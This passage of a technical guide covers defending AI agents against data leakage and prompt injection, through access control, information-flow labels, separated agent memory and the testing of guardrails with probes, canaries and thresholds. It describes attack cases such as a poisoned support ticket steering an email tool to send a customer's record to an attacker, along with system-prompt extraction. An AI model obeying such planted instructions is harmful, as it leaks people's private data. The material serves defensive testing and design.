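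Neither model was designed to judge function calls, so the poor results are not very surprising. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can detect leaks, because a call that emails a customer's record to a stranger can name a real function, include every parameter and match the user's request.

#### Stronger judges and their false alarms

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models as judges in *SKILLHARM*. The agents in their study use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, reference files and scripts. An attacker can publish a skill that contains harmful steps. In the first setting, those steps are in the package from the start. In the second, an innocent-looking task changes the package, and the harm follows when a later task reuses it.

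The judge receives the user's task, the skill files and everything the agent has done so far, and allows or blocks the next action. Ning and colleagues tried this on 200 recorded runs.

| Judge | Setting | Successful attacks missed | Other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Harmful from the start | 4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Changed by an earlier task | 12% | 40% |
| Sonnet 5 | Harmful from the start | 36% | 26% |
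| Sonnet 5 | Changed by an earlier task | 44% | 14% |

Neither judge would be good enough alone. One stops about two in five of the runs it should probably leave alone, and the other misses more than a third of the attacks. Long tasks add to the difficulty because they give a judge many chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly blocks 1% of actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of runs with 50 actions.

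The false alarm figures may be too high, though, because some of the "other runs", in which the attack did not succeed, may contain a real attempt that the judge was right to block. The judges' results also group data exfiltration with the benchmark's 11 other kinds of harm.

Users cannot be relied on to notice attacks that a judge misses, because the agent may still complete their task. Across six agents, this happened in an average of 48.1% of successful attacks in the first setting and 37.9% in the second.

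### Keeping data out of reach

The most reliable way to stop a model from leaking a document is not to give it the document. In a retrieval system, the operator can store a list of permitted readers with each document. The application then takes the user's identity from the login and searches only the documents that user may read. If a sales assistant may not read the board's minutes, the minutes never reach the model, so no question can make the model reveal them.

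The same method solves the order-address problem. The shop's lookup tool can be limited to the logged-in account's orders. It must take the account number from the login session, not from anything the user types or the model fills in. A stranger with someone else's order number then gets nothing, however he words the request.

Someone has to keep these permissions up to date. If the search index has its own copy of the permission lists, an employee who changes jobs may keep access to old documents until the next update. A summary or stored answer based on a restricted document needs the same restrictions as the original. Filtering also doesn't stop an agent that reads a document for an authorised user from passing it to someone else.

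Secrets can stay out of the model's input too. The order tool needs a database password but the model does not, so the password belongs in the tool's code or configuration. A confidential minimum price can move from the system prompt into a small program that accepts or rejects offers. A customer who makes enough offers can still work out the price, so the program should limit the number of offers. After these changes, a leaked system prompt should do much less damage.

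The third control limits where data can be sent. The shop's e-mail tool can always write to the address on the customer's account, so it does not need an address field. Without that field, the poisoned support ticket can no longer make the tool e-mail her record to an attacker. For web requests, the operator can restrict the tool to a list of permitted sites and have the chat window load images only from the shop's own server.

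A list of approved destinations needs maintenance, and a legitimate task that involves a new address will fail or wait for approval. An approved destination is also not always safe. For example, many people may be able to read a page on Notion, even though it is a single web address.

The furniture shop could probably manage with these fixed rules because its assistant has one tool and a narrow job. An office assistant that reads e-mail, edits documents and writes to new people every day needs rules that depend on the data it is sending.

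### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything made from that data. According to *SPA* (2026), agents need both a confidentiality label, which controls where data may go, and an integrity label, which records whether the data is trustworthy enough to influence an action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that checks both labels before a tool call. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If a text *x* draws on two sources, *y* and *z*, only people who may read both sources may read it:

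readers(*x*) = readers(*y*) ∩ readers(*z*).

The agent may send data *d* to a set of recipients *R* only if every recipient is on its list:

*R* ⊆ readers(*d*).

In the furniture shop, the customer and the support staff may read her order record. The attacker wrote the poisoned ticket, so he and the support staff may read that. The rule gives these results:

| Text to send | Permitted readers | To the customer | To the attacker |
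|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | Customer, support staff | Allowed | Blocked |
| Poisoned ticket | Attacker, support staff | Blocked | Allowed |
| A message based on both | Support staff | Blocked | Blocked |

The rule stops the theft however the attacker words the ticket, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. It is strict enough to also block the message to the customer in the last row, even if that message contains only her own delivery date, because the agent had already read the ticket. FIDES assumes that the output depends on every source the model has read, because the model reads them all as one stream of text. According to *APPA* (2026), some other systems count only the sources that they estimate to have influenced the output. That should block fewer harmless messages, but a wrong estimate could let private data through.

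FIDES reduces the problem by storing data in variables. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, the system can store the data and show the planning model only a variable name. The planning model can pass the order record to the e-mail tool without reading it, so the record keeps its own label and the customer can receive it. If the planning model needs to know something about the ticket, a second model without tools can read it and return a yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room for instructions.

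A separate rule uses the integrity label to allow a consequential call only if untrusted data did not influence it. Once the ticket's text has reached the planning model, the system blocks such calls.

#### Security and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an agent without defences, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES let 21 attacks through with its policy checks off and none with them on.

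The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Environment | No defence | Plain agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The variables recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using them. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's result on the travel tasks to 68%. Some failures are unavoidable under these rules because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule prevents.

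A score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo also needs caution. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested its own system and CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans. Every model tested resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even with the policy checks off, so a perfect score on those attacks is no evidence that the checks work. The FIDES result is more informative because some attacks succeeded when Costa and colleagues turned the checks off.

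#### Fewer requests for approval

An agent can ask a person to approve a call that the rules would block, but people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so that the model can avoid unnecessary violations.

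With the o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless e-mail contains ten tasks, the user can approve the e-mail once instead of approving ten separate tool calls. This saves time, but one careless approval could let a planted instruction trigger several actions.

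Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would reject harmful calls on AgentDojo, so the absence of successful attacks there follows from that assumption and was not measured. They did measure attacks on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Planted text diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. The legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so Prudentia never had to read the planted text, which is about the easiest case for this kind of defence.

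#### When the user is the attacker

FIDES and Prudentia treat the user as trusted. This suits an employee's assistant, but the furniture shop's users are members of the public. Both systems can allow a message to leave if either the decision to send it came from trusted input or all recipients are allowed to read the data. A dishonest customer's request would count as trusted input and could release another customer's record. The shop should therefore send a message only if all recipients are allowed to read the data, no matter who asked for it.

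Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal to stop outsiders from using ordinary requests to get data from someone's agent. It labels each sensitive record with its owner, based on where the record came from. A program outside the model then checks every call that writes or shares something, whether or not the model has noticed a privacy problem. They put the check outside the model because anyone who can influence the conversation can also influence the model's judgement of it. Their own attacks on an earlier defence that relied on such judgement obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items.

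FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3% across all the tests, and reduced it from 34.7% to zero in the live test with Gmail and Notion. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9% with the best alternative defence. However, the researchers were testing their own system, partly against their own attacks. FlowSeal still uses a language model to compare outgoing text with the protected records, but that model does not see the conversation. FlowSeal does not cover prompt injection, so an operator who worries about both kinds of attacker would need to combine it with something like FIDES.

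### Separating the agent's memory

An ordinary agent keeps every tool result in its input until the task ends, so it reads a planted instruction again at each later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes earlier injections more likely to succeed. In tasks with four tool calls, 60.5% of attacks succeeded when the planted text was in the first result, compared with 15.4% when it was in the second.

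Their system, AgentSys, keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's memory:

1. Before it calls a tool, the main agent declares which fields it wants back, such as an order's status and delivery date.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's full output and fills in those fields. It does not see the user's conversation.
3. The main agent accepts the result if it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. The system then discards the worker's memory.
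4. If the worker wants to use another tool that sends or changes something, a language model first compares the call with the user's request. This model does not see the tool's raw output.
5. If it refuses the call, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the output, and the worker tries again a limited number of times.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini.

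| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| PIGuard | 0.85% | 43.33% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 29.97% |
| AgentSys, separate memory only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |

Separate memory alone prevented more than nine-tenths of the successful attacks. PIGuard stopped almost as many attacks as the full system, but the agent's task completion rate was about 20 percentage points lower with PIGuard. Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves with a small model, so CaMeL's developers might well get better results.

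AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent (3.25 million against 0.82 million), which would matter for a busy service. Some attacks remain possible because a text field, such as a name, can still contain an instruction. When attackers adapted to the system, their success rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks.

AgentSys does not track who may receive data. If a customer asks for someone else's order, the worker can correctly extract the address and the main agent can disclose it. Separate memory protects against instructions hidden in documents, but the shop would still have to limit order lookups to the logged-in customer's own orders.

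### Mistaken labels and indirect signals

Labels protect data only if they are correct. If a price list is mistakenly labelled "public", the system will let anyone have it. Costa and colleagues could treat the sender and recipients of each e-mail in their tests as its permitted readers, but a company has to find an equally sensible rule for its invoices, chat logs and old spreadsheets.

Companies also need exceptions, because some tasks require releasing confidential data, as when a shop may have to give a courier a customer's address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that a policy authorise each exception and that the system keep checking it while the agent runs. Too many broad exceptions would allow the leaks that the labels were meant to prevent.

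FIDES also does not stop an observer from inferring confidential information from the agent's choices. Suppose the shop's assistant contacts an outside fraud-checking company only about orders above €5,000. Even if the message contains only an order number, the company learns that the order was large. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost all outside calls after the agent has read something confidential. Their checks do not cover the timing of calls either.

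## Testing a guardrail for leakage

To find out whether a guardrail stops leaks, an operator has to test it on the application it will protect, because public benchmarks cannot include that application's data or its rules on who may see what. The test has seven steps and should separately measure how many leakage attempts the guardrail flags, how often data still gets out, and how many ordinary requests it blocks.

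### 1. List the protected data and who may see it

For the furniture shop, the list might look like this.

| Data | Who may see it | Where it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers | Reply |
| Database password | Nobody, through the assistant | Reply or tool call |
| Minimum price of a sofa | Managers | Reply, including a series of yes or no answers |
| Order record | The customer who placed the order, and support staff | Reply or e-mail tool |
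| Old support ticket | The customer who wrote it, and support staff | Reply or e-mail tool |
| Return policy | Everyone | No restriction |

The return policy is on the list because a guardrail that stops the assistant from quoting it is also a failure.

### 2. Write probes for each kind of data

The tester writes leakage probes for every restricted item and every way it could leak. The kinds of probe needed depend on the application. The furniture shop needs plain requests, requests spread over several messages, and a test ticket with planted instructions. An assistant without tools does not need probes for tool calls. If customers write in several languages, the probes should cover those languages.

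Testing for leaks of customer records requires two test accounts. The tester asks the same question from both accounts about an order that one of them placed. The application should answer the account that placed the order and refuse the other. This mainly tests the permission check behind the guardrail.

### 3. Add ordinary and hard benign prompts

As Red Hat points out, a guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only attacks. The test should therefore also include harmless prompts that resemble what real users send. LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025) takes 500 prompts from each of eight public collections, two of which contain real chatbot conversations, and adds prompts in seven languages besides English. The shop can do better by sampling its own logs, as long as someone removes personal details and checks the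 sample for real attacks.

The test also needs benign prompts that resemble leakage attempts. For example, a customer might paste in her complaint letter and ask the assistant to repeat it word for word with the spelling corrected. *The Model's Tell* (2026) includes 550 harmless requests that resemble attempts to extract a system prompt. Some ask the model to reproduce the user's own text exactly. On the model GLM-5.2, one version of the paper's detector caught 84.9% of attacks and flagged 22.2% of these harmless requests. A better version caught 95.8% and flagged 9.6%. Even the better version would annoy quite a few customers who make such requests.

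### 4. Plant fake secrets

A fake secret, or canary, makes a leak easy to confirm. The tester sets up a copy of the application and puts a different invented value in each place that holds protected data, such as a nonworking key in the system prompt, an address for a fictional customer and a price for a fictional sofa. If one of these values appears in a reply or tool call, the tester knows where it came from. The values should be too unusual for the model to guess.

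Fake keys should look as random as real ones, though the test should also include a simple password if the operator's developers use them.

Real data is still useful for checking false alarms. For comparing two output scanners on real text, GitGuardian recommends that a person label everything either scanner found. If the tester checks only whether scanner B finds what scanner A found, the comparison leaves out anything A missed.

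### 5. Run the test with and without the guardrail

The run without the guardrail measures how often the model leaks by itself. The run with the guardrail needs the same inputs, model and settings. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the tester should run each probe several times.

LatticeFlow AI's example shows why the runs with and without a guardrail should measure the same thing. The model Qwen 3 32B rejected about 25% of hijacking attacks by itself, and the score with a guardrail was about 99%. But the second figure is the share of attack messages that the guardrail flagged, with no model involved. LatticeFlow AI also withheld the operator's instructions from the guardrail because the guardrail might mistake them for an attack. This setup is reasonable for measuring recall, but it can't show whether the application leaks data, so a leakage test also needs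 complete runs of the application.

The tester should record the version and settings of every component, because these change and earlier results may no longer apply. Waibl and colleagues repeated their tests of harmful-content detection about six months after the first run. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, detected 7.8 percentage points more of the harmful responses than before, while GPT-5.2 detected 4.3 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts.

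### 6. Record flags and leaks separately

Each probe needs one entry for the guardrail's verdict and another for whether protected data came out.

| Verdict | Did data come out? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | No | The guardrail may have stopped a leak; the run without it shows whether the attack would have worked |
| Flagged | Yes | The block came too late, or the guardrail only logs |
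| Not flagged | No | The model refused, another control worked or the attack failed |
| Not flagged | Yes | The guardrail missed a leak |
| None | Either | A check failed, or the model's provider blocked the request |

The two entries can differ a lot. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that injections succeeded 41% of the time against a seven-billion-parameter model with no other defence. Two widely used detectors were no better at catching the attacks that worked on this model than the ones that failed. Between 39% and 44% of the attacks they missed succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught.

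Testers should also count requests that end without a verdict separately. When Waibl and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a jailbreak detector, Anthropic's safety system sometimes stopped the request before the model gave a verdict. The false positive rate was 14.4% with these stops counted as flags and 3.5% with them left out. An operator should count them according to how the application handles them, so a stop that leaves the customer without an answer counts as a block.

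A search for the planted values is enough to confirm most leaks. System prompts need more, because the model may paraphrase them. Nayan and colleagues use four measures of how much of a system prompt an attacker has recovered:

- whether the whole prompt appears somewhere in the recovered text,
- whether the two texts are identical,
- how similar their embeddings are,
- how many short word sequences they share.

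A person should still read a sample of the replies in which none of these measures finds a leak.

The tester should also record how long the guardrail takes, including on the slowest requests. In Red Hat's test of NeMo Guardrails, the trained classifier took a median of 45 milliseconds, but one request in 20 took 294 milliseconds or longer.

### 7. Set thresholds on one set and report on another

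The tester should split the prompts into a tuning set and a test set before anyone looks at the scores, because tuning on the test prompts makes the results too optimistic. Variants of the same probe should go in the same set so that the test set doesn't contain near-copies of the tuning prompts.

A common way to set the threshold is to start from the share of harmless prompts that the operator is willing to block. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 1%, the tester sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so the guardrail flags the ten prompts above it, assuming no ties. The tester then measures recall and false positives on the second set at the same threshold.

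Setting a threshold on harmless prompts works only if those prompts resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals and a simpler one that measures how unusual the text is. They set thresholds to allow 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model it was attached to. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5% false positives.

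Thresholds based on real users' prompts lowered MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but they also lowered its recall. With Llama 2, the average share of attacks MTK caught across 12 families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier 96.5% depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of harmless prompts.

A small change in a detector's threshold can also change its recall a great deal. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK's recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator should therefore measure recall at a range of thresholds, even if only one will be used in production. These were jailbreak detectors, but leakage detectors could have the same problem.

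An LLM judge's prompt is also a setting. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four prompts for the same judge. The judge caught 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false positives under one prompt, and 93% with 18.9% false positives under another. The tester should choose the judge's prompt on the first set and keep it fixed afterwards.

### A threshold example from BELLS-O

Two subsets of the in-house jailbreak data in BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, show what a test without hard benign prompts would miss. Each prompt is a list of questions and answers, and all but one of the questions are harmless filler. The remaining question, which is the one being tested, comes last in the first subset and earlier in the second. Each subset has 620 prompts in which the tested question is harmful and 100 in which it is harmless.

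| Detector | Harmful flagged, question at end | Harmless flagged, question at end | Harmful flagged, question earlier | Harmless flagged, question earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52.4% | 64% | 51.6% | 62% |
| Lakera Guard | 92.6% | 41% | 91.6% | 49% |
| PIGuard | 5.6% | 1% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 2.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 91.1% | 0% | 91.8% | 0% |

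LLM Guard's recall was about 52%, but it flagged an even larger share of the harmless prompts. At this setting, a flag was therefore no evidence that a prompt was harmful. The same scanner flagged only about 0.5% of the harmless prompts in the injection datasets, so the question-and-answer format probably triggered the false flags here.

Lakera Guard distinguished the two groups, but it would block nearly half of the harmless requests in this format. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but also catch fewer attacks. PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 raise few false alarms but detect almost no attacks.

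Waibl and colleagues ran each product at one setting, so the table does not show how quickly recall would fall as the threshold rises. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares two thresholds for one classifier. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the false positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also lowered recall on attacks against agents from 99.2% to 91.5%. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how many harmless requests the application gets and how much damage a leak would do.

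If a detector gives harmful and harmless prompts similar scores, no threshold can separate them. GPT-5.4 flagged over 91% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so the two groups can be told apart. But it took almost a second per prompt on average, compared with about 20 milliseconds for LLM Guard.

### Three calculations

#### How many alarms are real

This example uses the same traffic as the furniture shop's precision example, but treats it as one day's total of 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 2.6% false positive rate would give these results.

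| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless prompts | 2,597 | 97,303 |

Only 90 of the 2,687 alarms, or about 3%, are real. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need about 45 hours to check the day's alarms. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real.

Precision can also change a lot when only a few verdicts change. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a small guardrail model, reports results from two test programs on the same 945 responses, 6.5% of which were harmful. One program recorded 15 more false positives and one more miss than the other, which lowered precision from 68.9% to 56.8%. The published figures imply that recall fell only from about 84% to 82%.

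#### How much 65 probes can establish

If a guardrail catches 52 of 65 leakage probes, its measured recall is 80%. A different set of 65 similar probes might give a different result. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.8, n = 65 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 69% to 88%. If the guardrail caught 320 of 400 probes, the interval would run from about 76% to 84%. An operator who needs to know whether recall is above 75% would therefore need several hundred probes of that kind.

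The formula assumes that the probes are independent, but variants of one request are not. One of BELLS-O's jailbreak datasets has 8,233 attacks built from only ten requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate that this makes the statistical variance about 53 times as large, so the dataset is only as informative as roughly 155 independent attacks. Writing ten new probes is usually more informative than rewording an old one ten times.

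False positive rates have the same uncertainty. A guardrail that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a true rate of up to 1.3%, or about 1,300 false alarms a day in the example above. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 4,300 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

Comparing two guardrails on the same probes can reveal smaller differences. McNemar's test, which Waibl and colleagues used, counts only the probes where one guardrail was right and the other wrong. On 1,100 harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard caught 34 that PolyGuard-Qwen missed, and PolyGuard-Qwen caught 12 that Qwen3Guard missed. This difference is statistically significant, even though the two guardrails' confidence intervals overlap.

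#### What a second check adds

Suppose an input check misses 40% of leakage attempts and an output check misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of attempts get past both. If the input check also misses every attempt that the output check misses, 30% get past both, and adding the input check prevents no further leaks.

The tester can measure the overlap by checking what share of the attempts missed by the input check also get past the output check. In the worst case above, 75% of them do, so 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%, of all attempts get past both checks. Two classifiers trained only on English attacks are likely to both miss attacks in Portuguese. A classifier on the prompt and an exact search for passwords in the reply have less in common, so their misses probably overlap less.

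False alarms also add up. If the input check wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary exchanges and the output check 1%, together they wrongly block between 2% and 3%, or 2.98% if their errors are independent.

### Errors that make a result misleading

A pooled score can hide a failure on leakage. If a guardrail catches 95% of 900 jailbreaks and 20% of 100 leakage probes, its overall recall is 87.5%. Similarly, MTK on Llama 3 caught an average of 74.2% of attacks across the 12 families but only one of the 500 prompts in one family. The AUC for that family was 0.918, so AUC would not have revealed the problem either. A test report should give the recall and number of probes for each kind of leakage.

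Operators can also use separate scores to check whether better detection of one kind of attack has worsened detection of another. MTK kept missing one family, so Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of that family to MTK's comparison data. With the model Vicuna, recall on that family rose from about 1% to 100%, but average recall on the other 11 families fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. An operator who adds leakage examples to a detector should also rerun the jailbreak and injection tests.

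Another error is to use only public probes, which the guardrail's developers may have trained on. An operator can check for this by scoring public and new probes separately, as Young did. He also examined the prompts that at least seven of his ten guardrails got wrong, looking for common blind spots. Some leakage probes that most guardrails get wrong may be impossible for anyone to judge from the text.

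Testers can also mistakenly credit the guardrail with the model's own refusals. In *Confidently Wrong*, 59% of the injections failed against the larger model without help from a detector. A test that counted every failed attack as a success for the guardrail would have given a score of 59% to a guardrail that did nothing.

Finally, the leak checks may be turned off, as in an LLM Guard installation that runs only the injection scanner. Before the full run, the tester should trigger each check once, for example by having the test assistant reply with a fake card number that passes the checksum. If the log shows no alarm, the tester should fix the configuration before starting the full run.
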